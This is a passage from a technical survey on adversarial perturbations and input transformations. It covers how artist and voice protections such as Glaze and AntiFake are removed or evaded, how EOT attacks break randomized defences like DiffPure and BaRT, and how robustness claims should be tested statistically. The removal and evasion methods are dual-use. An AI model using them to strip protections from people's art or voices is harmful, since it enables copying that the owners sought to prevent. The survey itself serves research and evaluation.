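| Glaze | 0.910 | 0.490 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, better version | 0.801 | 0.142 |
| MetaCloak | 0.432 | −0.151 |

PhotoGuard and Glaze gave no protection in this test, but neither was designed for it. MetaCloak roughly halved the detection score. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.489, close to the largest possible for their mean, so most pictures must have scored near 0 or 1. Over 40% of the generated pictures probably still showed a clear face.

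EOT accounted for most of the improvement. A version of Anti-DreamBooth had a detection score of 0.879. Adding only the surrogate models lowered the score to 0.787, and adding only EOT lowered it to 0.515. But the optimisation and the test used the same four transformations. The test also applied all four together, so it does not show the effect of cropping or resizing alone.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. When Liu and colleagues uploaded protected photographs to Replicate, a commercial training service whose processing they did not control, the detection score fell from 98.9% to 21.8%. The protection was weaker when the service fine-tuned only a small number of added parameters.

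They also tried processing that the optimisation had not included. Super-resolution uses a trained network to enlarge a picture and fill in plausible detail. In the table, a higher face detection score means weaker protection.

| Additional processing | Ordinary fine-tuning | With blur, flip, crop and resize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.296 | 0.432 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.496 | 0.616 |
| Super-resolution | 0.876 | 0.824 |
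| Unprotected photographs, for comparison | 0.897 | 0.903 |

JPEG compression restored between a third and two fifths of the lost score. Super-resolution restored 97% of the lost score with ordinary fine-tuning and 83% with the four transformations.

### The case against protecting artists' styles

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each artist. Three of their four methods for getting around the protection only process the pictures with ordinary image tools before fine-tuning, so a copier needs neither special skill nor access to the model's parameters.

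In one study, people compared an imitation made from protected pictures with one made from unprotected pictures, and chose which was better in quality and which was closer to the artist's style. If the protection had no effect, they would choose each imitation half the time. With the most effective single method of getting around the protection, the median preference for the imitation from protected pictures was above 40% for every protection tool. The tools therefore had some effect, but not enough for an artist to depend on.

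Glaze was weaker than expected even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred imitations made from protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software. A protector who considers only changes to the picture therefore overlooks the software, which the copier also chooses.

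When the best of the four methods was chosen for each picture, people liked the results at least as much as imitations made from unprotected art. This comparison favours the copier, who gets four attempts against one, and the same ratings were used to choose the best attempt and to score it. The raters were mostly not artists. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most did not want to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools.

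Glaze's developers responded to an earlier attack, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They ran the IMPRESS code and found that it had little effect for artists who were not already well represented in the model's training data. Hönig and colleagues did not find this limitation in their own best method, which had a success rate of 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

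Hönig and colleagues informed the tools' developers before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues acknowledge that the update addresses the specific methods they tested, and *GLEAN* (2024) reports that the Glaze team claims it better resists attacks that add noise or discard information. The update cannot protect pictures already published with an older version.

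When Glaze's developers released it, they told users that future attacks could defeat it, and they describe it as a first step while legal and regulatory efforts continue. They also found that it helps artists who start using it late. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures carried the perturbation, raters still judged the protection successful in 87% of ratings. Hönig and colleagues reply that a false sense of security can harm artists, who may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

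### Models that learn to recognise the perturbation

If anyone can download a protection tool, copiers can use it to make their own examples of protected pictures. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a model on such examples to recognise and remove the perturbations. They tested it on several tools, including Glaze and NightShade, which misleads a model in training about what a picture shows. LightShed detected 99.98% of NightShade-protected pictures and flagged no unprotected ones.

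Those figures measure detection, and a model that can detect a perturbation may not be able to remove it cleanly. Foerster and colleagues report that removal was also effective. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed as also estimating the perturbation itself, which is possible only if the perturbation is regular enough to learn.

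The LightShed researchers present their work as a way to improve protection. According to the project page, they share the code only on request and for research. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Foerster said that artists need to know they are still at risk.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose models that turn one picture into another can defeat existing protections, so a copier may not need a model built to remove them. The researchers expect the threat to grow as these models improve, and they informed the developers of the affected tools.

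Many protections against editing target the encoder of a latent diffusion model, because computing a gradient through the whole model takes a lot of computation. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that these protections do not work against some newer editing models. A copier can therefore get around them by switching to one of those models, without altering the file.

### Voices and music

A voice-cloning model usually summarises a speaker's voice as a vector called a speaker embedding, then generates new speech to match it. AntiFake, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, perturbs a recording so that its embedding moves away from the speaker's own. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) explains that AntiFake uses an ensemble of models to make the perturbation transfer to unknown cloning systems. Using an ensemble does not by itself make the perturbation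 robust to compression or a room's echo.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeSpeech* that earlier protections are vulnerable to robust training, in which the person copying a voice trains the speech model in a way that reduces the effect of perturbations. SafeSpeech uses a surrogate model to make perturbations meant to work on many speech synthesisers.

HarmonyCloak, a tool for instrumental music, lowers the model's training loss instead of raising it. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives the objective as

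$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\ -\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}f_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-p}+\delta_{t-p})$$

where $x_t$ is the music at time $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives it after hearing the previous $p$ values. If the perturbation makes every next value easy to predict, the loss is close to zero and training has almost nothing to correct. The formula includes no resampling, compression or playback. If one of these removes the perturbation, the loss rises again and the model can learn from the music.

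Some evidence suggests that voice protections tend to survive ordinary processing. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective at removing adversarial perturbations from sound, though this general judgement may not hold for a particular tool. Neural codecs may remove the perturbations better, as they did in Prescott and colleagues' tests on speech recognisers. A claim that a protection survives re-recording needs a separate playback test, as does a claim about an over-the-air attack.

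Fan and colleagues focused on restoration by trained models. They tested three protections against six cloning methods, assuming that the copier does not know which protection the speaker used. Existing restoration models removed much of the perturbation but also made different speakers' embeddings more alike, which made the clones worse. They added a second model that corrects the restored speech using its phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and this produced better clones than the earlier restoration methods.

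The phonemes are useful because the words in a protected recording must stay intelligible. The protector also has a harder goal than the copier, because the protector must keep the clone from fooling both human listeners and speaker verification systems, while the copier may need to fool only one of them.

Fan and colleagues then gave the protector full access to the restoration model and its gradients, but perturbations that survived restoration were still difficult to create. This does not prove that none exist. The codec tests showed that an optimisation can also fail because its gradient is poor, and the many random steps in diffusion-based restoration could cause the same problem.

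### Why known transformations do not cover a later restoration model

Cropping, blurring and JPEG compression apply fixed rules to any picture. Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds a perturbation that mostly survives these transformations, often by making it coarser or stronger. A restoration model instead learns from many examples what clean pictures or speech are like, and can use the rest of the file to estimate what the perturbation has changed.

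In the earlier eight-pixel example, the coarse pattern survived when the software halved the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels. A model that has learned to recognise the pattern can still subtract it completely, and a stronger, more regular pattern may be easier to learn.

The protector can add a known restoration model to the transformation distribution if the model's gradient is usable. This prepares the perturbation for that model but not for a later one trained on examples from the updated tool. Each added model also widens the distribution, which usually requires a larger perturbation that damages the work more visibly or audibly.

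Protection is also difficult because people must still recognise the artist's style or the speaker's voice in the protected file, so the file still contains the information a copier wants. A restoration model may not be able to recover that information, but a protector cannot rule out future recovery by testing against today's methods.

### Help from the developers of generative models

Salman and colleagues recognised in 2023 that PhotoGuard might not work on future models, and proposed making model developers responsible for the protection. Developers would offer a service that adds the perturbation, then train their later models to respond to it as current models do. The perturbation would act as a planted trigger, so a picture protected today would stay protected against those later models.

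This removes the protector's disadvantage only where developers cooperate. It does not stop a copier from using a model whose developer refuses, or from removing the perturbation before giving the picture to the model. Salman and colleagues suggest that policy could encourage or compel developers to cooperate. They aim to make malicious editing harder rather than impossible, since anyone with enough skill can still do it by hand.

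## Testing defences that transform the input

If cropping or filtering weakens a perturbation, a model's owner can crop or filter every input before the model classifies it, using the same tools as someone who copies a protected picture. Some defences choose the transformation at random so that the attacker cannot prepare for a particular one. Others try to restore the original input. Testers evaluate these defences by including their transformations in an EOT attack and measuring how much accuracy remains.

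### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

In the earlier four-pixel example, suppose the model shifts half of its inputs as a defence, and the attacker may change each pixel by two steps. The label changes once the score rises by 12. A perturbation fitted to the unshifted picture raises the score by 16 without the shift but only 4 with it, so a tester who uses it reports 50% accuracy. The EOT perturbation raises the score by 12 in both cases, which reduces the model's accuracy to zero.

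Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this kind of mistake in published work. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that seem strong only because gradient attacks cannot find a useful direction. Randomness is one cause they identify. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

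The attacker knows the network, the defence and the distribution of its random transformations, but not which transformation the model will draw for a given input.

### Random resizing and image filters

One of the seven was a defence by Xie and colleagues, who also used nearly the same operation in the input-diversity attack described earlier. The defence resizes each picture to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested it with attacks on the undefended classifier, on one fixed combination and on a small set of fixed combinations. The strongest attack left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally classified correctly. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible.

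Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack on a small set of combinations had overfitted to that set. When they drew new combinations during the optimisation instead, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.0%, with no pixel value changed by more than about 8 out of 255. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten out of ten random draws. This rule is strict, since an example that fools the classifier in 95% of draws passes only 60% of the time.

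Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the picture. One of these drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, while the other replaces small patches with similar ones from clean pictures. The best versions kept over 60% accuracy under attack. They attributed this largely to the attacker not knowing which random choices the defence had made.

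Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against the random crops, a stand-in gradient against the colour reduction and JPEG compression, and combined the two against the rebuilding methods. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and every attack reached its chosen target class. The patch method may be harder to defeat for an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

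### BaRT and its re-evaluation

A defender can combine many kinds of random transformation if one is not enough. Raff and colleagues did this in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) and reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of earlier defences.

Sitawarin and colleagues could not obtain the original code for BaRT, so they rebuilt it and tested it on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The type of attack used in the original evaluation left accuracy at 52%, while an attack using exact gradients where available reduced it to 25%.

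BaRT might have failed because Raff and colleagues chose its settings badly. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built their own defence from 33 transformations, including blurs, added noise, colour changes and rotations. They used an automatic search to adjust the strength of each transformation, and how often the model applied it, to make the defence as robust as possible. They used only differentiable transformations, so that poor stand-in gradients could not inflate the defence's accuracy. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

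| Attack | ImageNet classes, budget 16 of 255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Testing with standard EOT would have overstated the defence's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs by at least 64 points. The first improvement on standard EOT was to average the class scores instead of the losses, and to maximise the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class. Gradients of this loss vary less from draw to draw than those of the usual EOT loss.

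The second improvement relies on the network being a ResNet, in which each block adds its output to its input. The gradient therefore flows back both through the block and around it, and the attack halves the part that comes through the block. This reduced the variance of the gradients across draws, and among the attacks that Sitawarin and colleagues compared, lower variance correlated with greater success.

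The third was momentum. A single setting worked well in one test and badly in another, so they averaged several. Removing momentum raised the model's accuracy under attack from 6% to 51%. Keeping momentum but using the usual loss left accuracy at 23%.

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for models without randomness, was the weakest attack in the table. It usually stops when the model first misclassifies a picture. If the defence is random, that misclassification can happen by chance, so the attack can stop before the example works reliably. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried counting the attack as successful if the model misclassified the picture even once during it, but accuracy was still 77%.

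### Cleaning a picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. A defence called DiffPure uses such a model to add noise to the input picture and remove it step by step, then passes the result to a classifier. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation. Both adding and removing the noise involve random draws.

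*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) lists published estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64%, using approximate gradients. Two later groups estimated 46.84%, using EOT with full gradients, and 45.83%. A fourth estimate, from a test that removed the effect of randomness, was 16.8%.

In their own tests, Liu and Wei used the same random draws for the attack and the evaluation, and compared the results with attacks made without knowledge of the draws. The ImageNet attacks used stand-in gradients because full gradients took too much computation.

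| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary gradient attack, draws unknown | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| EOT with 15 samples, draws unknown | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary gradient attack, draws known | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Liu and Wei argue that EOT resembles a transfer attack, because each set of random draws turns the diffusion model into a slightly different function. The attacker optimises against some of these functions, and the test uses another. To measure how much the functions differ, Liu and Wei made perturbations for two different sets of draws and found an average correlation of only 0.08 between them. The correlation between an EOT perturbation and one made for the test draws was 0.17.

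A simple calculation suggests how much more samples could help. Suppose the best perturbations for any two sets of draws have the same length and a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $K$ of them then has a correlation with the best perturbation for a new set of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho=0.08$, this is about 0.21 for 15 samples and approaches only 0.28 as $K$ grows. EOT averages gradients at each step rather than finished perturbations, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest that even with unlimited samples, EOT's perturbation would be far from the one an attacker could make if they knew the draws.

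The standard EOT objective is still the expected loss on a random test draw, because it averages the loss of each random version separately. Liu and Wei describe EOT as attacking the average output of all the versions, although the test uses only one. Their description relies on an approximation that they acknowledge is not exact for the cross-entropy loss.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what the attacker knows. The defence loses accuracy when the attacker knows its random draws, and Liu and Wei attribute the accuracy it had before to gradient masking rather than robustness. Under the rules that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used, the attacker cannot know the draws, so some of that accuracy may be a real benefit of the randomness. Testing with known draws is right if the software reuses a random seed that an attacker can discover.

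Randomness also protects a model less when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an example fools the model in 30% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 59.3% for EOT is also only an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who does not know the random draws. Liu and Wei ran the EOT attack once, with 40 steps, because it takes so much computation, and they suggest that many more samples might lower the figure. Sitawarin and colleagues' best attack on their own random defence needed more than 1,000 steps. The earlier estimates of about 46% also suggest that a stronger attack is possible, although differences in the models may explain part of the gap.

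The random-resizing defence suggests that a new random draw is not enough in itself to stop an attack. Its test draws could also differ from those used in the optimisation, yet the EOT examples worked in ten draws out of ten. Resizing by up to about 10% leaves much of a picture's structure intact, so one perturbation can work for many draws. In DiffPure, by contrast, changing the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned picture as small changes to the input did. EOT should work less well when the best perturbations for different draws have less in common.

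### What the cleaning does to a picture

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure moved attacked pictures further from their originals, raising the average Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Liu and Wei attribute the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the random draws to compression rather than to recovery of the originals. With the draws fixed, cleaning moves nearby versions of a picture closer together, so less of the perturbation reaches the classifier.

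Accuracy under attack rose as the cleaning compressed perturbations more strongly:

| Steps of added noise | Share of a small random perturbation that remains | Accuracy, draws known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

More noise also removes more of the original picture, so a defender cannot keep adding steps without eventually losing accuracy on unaltered pictures.

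Liu and Wei also propose a geometric explanation for why attacks made for other draws are weak. In their model, a perturbation fools the classifier once its component along a particular direction passes a threshold. They tested this on the CIFAR-10 classifier, without a diffusion model, by gradually turning random perturbations towards an adversarial direction. For most of the 1,000 pictures, accuracy dropped sharply rather than declining steadily.

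A correlation of 0.17 means that only 17% of an EOT perturbation's length points in the best direction for the test draws. Attacks made for other draws still did better than random perturbations with the same correlation, so correlation doesn't fully explain how well these attacks transfer.

### Fixed filters on vision transformers

In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested EOT against five ways of processing an image. Their ten models included vision transformers, hybrids that also extract local features, and ordinary convolutional networks. They attacked 1,000 photographs that every model classified correctly, with a max-norm budget of 4 out of 255. The table gives error rates after processing, first averaged over all ten models and then for two of them.

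| Processing | All models, no EOT | All models, EOT | ViT-B/16, no EOT | ViT-B/16, EOT | ResNet-50, no EOT | ResNet-50, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 79.0% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 61.4% | 95.7% |
| Averaging similar patches | 30.5% | 81.0% | 35.9% | 86.4% | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 40.2% | 90.2% | 58.5% | 94.4% | 26.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 53.9% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 27.9% | 85.4% |
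| Crop and rescale | 87.9% | 83.5% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 86.8% | 79.4% |

EOT raised the error rate of every model for the first four methods. Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that the examples stayed adversarial under all the transformations except cropping and rescaling. But the models still misclassified 64% to 98% of the EOT examples after the crop. EOT did not improve on the ordinary attack in this case, and it did slightly worse for nine of the ten models.

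The crop removed only two pixels from each edge, which is mild enough for many ordinary adversarial examples to survive. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that cropping moves the perturbation to new positions, but this doesn't explain why EOT failed to help, because the optimisation included the crop. The optimisation may have made the perturbations more robust to the other four transformations but less robust to the crop.

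These results show that an attacker can use EOT to make one example that survives several known filters. They are weaker evidence against Liu and Wei's argument, because the test applied the same five transformations as the optimisation, whereas DiffPure makes so many random draws that a test is very unlikely to repeat a combination the attacker has already seen.

### Comparing transcripts of a sound

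Transformations can help detect attacks on a speech recogniser as well as weaken them. *WaveGuard* transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and compares the two transcripts. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same transcript both times. If the original recording gives "open the door" and a filtered copy gives "what time is it", the difference suggests that someone has altered the recording.

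*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) reports that WaveGuard's transformations include rounding the samples more coarsely, lowering the sampling rate and filtering, and that WaveGuard detected examples from four existing attacks with high success rates. An earlier detector by Yang and colleagues transcribes a section of the recording on its own and compares the result with the transcript of the whole.

High detection rates against existing attacks do not establish robustness to an attacker who knows about the comparison. Such an attacker can minimise

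$$L(x')+L(g(x'))$$

where $L$ is the recogniser's loss for the target phrase and $g$ is the transformation. This is EOT with two equally likely cases, the original recording and the transformed one. If the attack succeeds in both, the transcripts agree and the detector raises no alarm. Choosing $g$ at random from several transformations would require the attacker to average over all of them.

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for DeepSpeech had to be about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. A detector that compared transcripts before and after compression would miss an example made this way, but a listener would be more likely to notice it. A test of a transcript detector should therefore report how loud a perturbation must be to evade the detector, and how often the detector flags unaltered speech.

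### Training on transformation-robust examples

Adversarial training can also use examples that survive transformations. In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that makes several fixed crops of each picture, passes them through the same network and averages the results. During training, they optimised each perturbation against all the crops together. The classifier makes no random choices, so its gradient has no sampling noise.

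The table compares it with standard adversarial training under projected gradient descent. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Data | Standard adversarial training | Training on transformation-robust examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 92.75% | 93.85% |

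Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose slightly in all three cases. The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is uncertain because Yao and colleagues report about 47% for the same baseline elsewhere in the paper. The attack in the table used only seven steps on CIFAR-10, and the new classifier's accuracy fell to 50.3% with 20 steps.

On MNIST, Yao and colleagues also trained a network on perturbations made for each crop separately, but still averaged over the crops at test time. Its accuracy under attack was 93.4%, almost the same as with standard training. The gain therefore seems to come from training on perturbations that work across crops, rather than from the extra crops alone. The researchers suggest that perturbations made for single crops push the network's parameters in conflicting directions.

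They also checked for misleading gradients by testing adversarial examples transferred from other networks. These were less effective than direct attacks on the new classifier, as expected when the gradient is useful.

Training is harder when the defence is random, because every training step needs an attack strong enough to fool it. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random defence with a 50-step version of their improved attack. This raised accuracy under attack on the ImageNet photographs only from 6.3% to 8.7%, while an ordinary adversarially trained network without random transformations reached 37.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the ordinary network's 45.3%. They think training with a 1,000-step attack might work on the ImageNet photographs, but it required too much computation to try.

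## Judging whether an example is robust

Just as weak attacks made some defences look strong, a lenient success criterion, missing controls or hand-picked examples can make an attack look strong.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected advice on testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and most of it also applies to a claim that an example survives transformations. They first ask for a threat model stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically. A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reported attacks that broke thirteen published defences, although researchers had already tested almost all of them with attacks designed for the defence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends validating ready-made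 attack software before relying on it.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the threat model and the success criterion before testing.
2. Draw three separate sets of transformations: one for the optimisation, one for choosing settings and candidates, and one for the final score.
3. Test some conditions outside the transformation distribution, and report them separately.
4. Put the unaltered input through the same path, along with one that carries a harmless alteration of the same size.
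5. Count target outputs, other wrong outputs and correct outputs separately, and give an interval based on the number of independent cases.
6. Repeat the test at several perturbation budgets, and run the optimisation more than once.
7. Ask people whether they still perceive the original content and whether they notice the alteration.

Athalye and colleagues followed the second step for their simulated objects. They used one held-out sample to choose the distance penalty and another to compute the final score.

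### What counts as success

The printed turtle was classified as its target in 82 of 100 photographs and misclassified in 98, so its score differs by 16 points depending on whether success means the target label or any wrong label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that papers usually report whichever result makes the stronger claim. Attack papers tend to report targeted success, since an attack that reaches its target has also produced a wrong answer, while defence papers tend to report untargeted attacks, since a model that resists those also resists targeted ones.

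Speech adds further choices. Suppose the target phrase is "open the front door" and a tester plays two adversarial examples ten times each.

| Example | Transcripts | Word error rate | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "open the front floor" ten times | 25% | 0% |
| B | The exact phrase five times, nothing five times | 50% | 50% |

Example A has the better word error rate but never delivers the command. Similarly, in Imperio's most reverberant setting, doubling the length of the shortest simulated echoes lowered the word error rate by about four points but still produced no perfect transcriptions.

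Yakura and Sakuma tracked the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcript into the target, because it shows progress while exact success is still zero. It is less useful as a final score, because successful plays have a distance of zero and lower the average, which makes the failures look closer to the target than they were. One of their examples for "open the door" succeeded in 60% of plays and had an average edit distance of 1.8, so the failed plays were wrong by 4.5 characters on average.

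Counting how often an attack fools a single model may overstate its success against a complete system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected, probably because these systems commonly keep detected signs in memory. If one detection is enough to store a sign, an attack that hides it in 90% of frames has only about a 4% chance of hiding it in all of 30 independent frames.

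### Controls

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, tested patches on photographs of road signs. The detector Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of the signs with a 10-by-10-inch patch on each, but that figure includes signs it would have missed anyway. It missed 20.2% without any patch, so the patch added about 30 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues reported a success rate of 39.2% because they counted only signs that the detector found without the patch.

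A complete control also covers part of the surface, as the plain white patch did in the AdvAD tests. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each vehicle-roof decal with a control of the same size. They found that much of the raw success against detectors came from the presence of an applied object. After they subtracted the control's rate, the decals' gain was no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector in the main comparison.

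Natural changes to an image can also cause errors without any adversarial pattern. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) used an image editor to change a photograph's background, its weather, or the object's material and colour. A language model proposed the edits and used the classifier's scores to improve them. With at most 100 queries per picture, their method fooled the classifier ResNet-50 more often than the best competing method, which succeeded 82.6% of the time.

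If a model misreads a photograph of an adversarial sign in snow, the snow may have caused the error. To check, the tester needs a photograph of the unaltered sign in the same snow, taken from the same position.

Song and colleagues' method, however, searches for edits that fool the model, so its success rate is not the error rate for ordinary weather. If each edit had an independent 2% chance of fooling the model, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 87% of the time. The right control for an EOT example uses random natural changes, drawn the same way for the altered and unaltered inputs.

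Song and colleagues also tightened their success criterion. An edit can add an object from another ImageNet class to the scene, and a classifier that names this object has not really made a mistake. They therefore counted an attack as failed if the editing instruction had named the class that the classifier predicted, which was true of 0.9% to 6.5% of the instructions.

### Realistic tests against simple simulation

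REAP contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, software estimates the perspective from four points on the sign's outline and the lighting from its range of pixel values. It then draws a digital patch on the sign with the same perspective and lighting. To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with the drawn versions. Matching the perspective placed the patch's corners more accurately than only moving and scaling it.

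They compared this with a simpler kind of simulation common in earlier work. It pastes one synthetic picture of each sign type at a random position on a background and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives attack success rates.

| Detector | One small patch, simple simulation | One small patch, REAP | Two large patches, simple simulation | Two large patches, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
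| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

The simple simulation overstated success in every row, and a fixed correction would not fix this because the error differed between detectors. In the simulation, a small patch fooled YOLOF much more often than Faster R-CNN, but on REAP the two were equally vulnerable. Lighting had the largest effect, and when Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

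Each test used patches optimised in its own setting, so part of the gap between their results may come from real signs being harder to optimise for, rather than from the same patch failing in a more realistic test. REAP is also still a simulation, so its patches were not printed or photographed.

Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that patches are less of a threat than people had believed depends on the patch size. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches, roughly the area that Eykholt and colleagues' stickers covered, still succeeded against ordinary detectors on more than 80% of signs.

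Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, studied when simple simulation goes wrong. They built 3D reconstructions of real scenes from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each reconstruction, and rendered it from new positions. In seven scenes, they also photographed the physical patch from matching positions. The overall success rates in their renderings had 99.3% agreement with those in the photographs, compared with 93.5% for a method that transforms a flat patch and pastes it into the picture.

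The flat method could be seriously wrong despite the 93.5% agreement. At close range and steep angles, it could predict high success where the physical patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can keep its front-facing appearance when a real one would be foreshortened or partly out of sight. Yuan and Zhang therefore report an "operational envelope", the set of distances and angles at which the patch works, instead of one average. A tester without a reconstructed scene can do something similar by listing the success rate for each distance and angle.

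### How much a count can prove

A success rate from a limited number of trials needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 82 hits in 100 photographs, this gives 73% to 88%. If every trial succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. Ten hits in ten plays therefore leave a lower limit of 72%, and it takes 73 hits in 73 plays to raise the limit to 95%.

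A count of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. None of the 25 people who heard each of Yakura and Sakuma's clips made out the target phrase, but the upper bound on the share of listeners who would is still 13% for each clip. In Shrestha and colleagues' test of printed decals, the attack did not detectably carry over from simulation. But the upper bound on the physical success rate was 13.3%, above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test was too small to tell whether the decals had failed or had worked as well as in simulation.

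STROKE's 46% success rate on photographs can't have an interval at all, because the number of photographs is unknown.

These intervals assume that the trials are independent. Successive video frames are not. If each group contains $m$ trials and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a tester drives past a sign ten times and keeps 60 frames from each drive. With a correlation of 0.5, the 600 frames are worth about 20. An observed success rate of 82% then has an interval of roughly 60% to 93%, instead of the 79% to 85% that 600 independent frames would give.

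*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed 30 types of patch under different lighting, distances and angles, in 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. The photographs cover many conditions, but a conclusion about patches in general is based on only 30 of them.

Playing an audio example repeatedly in one room doesn't show how often it would work in other rooms. Suppose an example always works in half of all rooms and never works in the rest. Ten plays in one room would then all succeed or all fail, even though the success rate across rooms is 50%. Repeated plays do measure the effect of background noise and small timing differences in that room. Testers can learn more about other rooms by playing the example once in each of ten rooms than by playing it ten times in one.

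*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames are not a fair way to compare patches. Its protocol uses life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting and shows the patches on a screen. This tests every patch under the same conditions, but it does not account for printing errors because the patches are never printed.

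### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose an attacker makes 500 audio examples, each with a true success rate of 60%, and plays each one ten times. The chance that a given example succeeds in all ten plays is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does is 95%. The attacker can then report a success rate of 100% for an example that will, on average, fail in four of its next ten plays.

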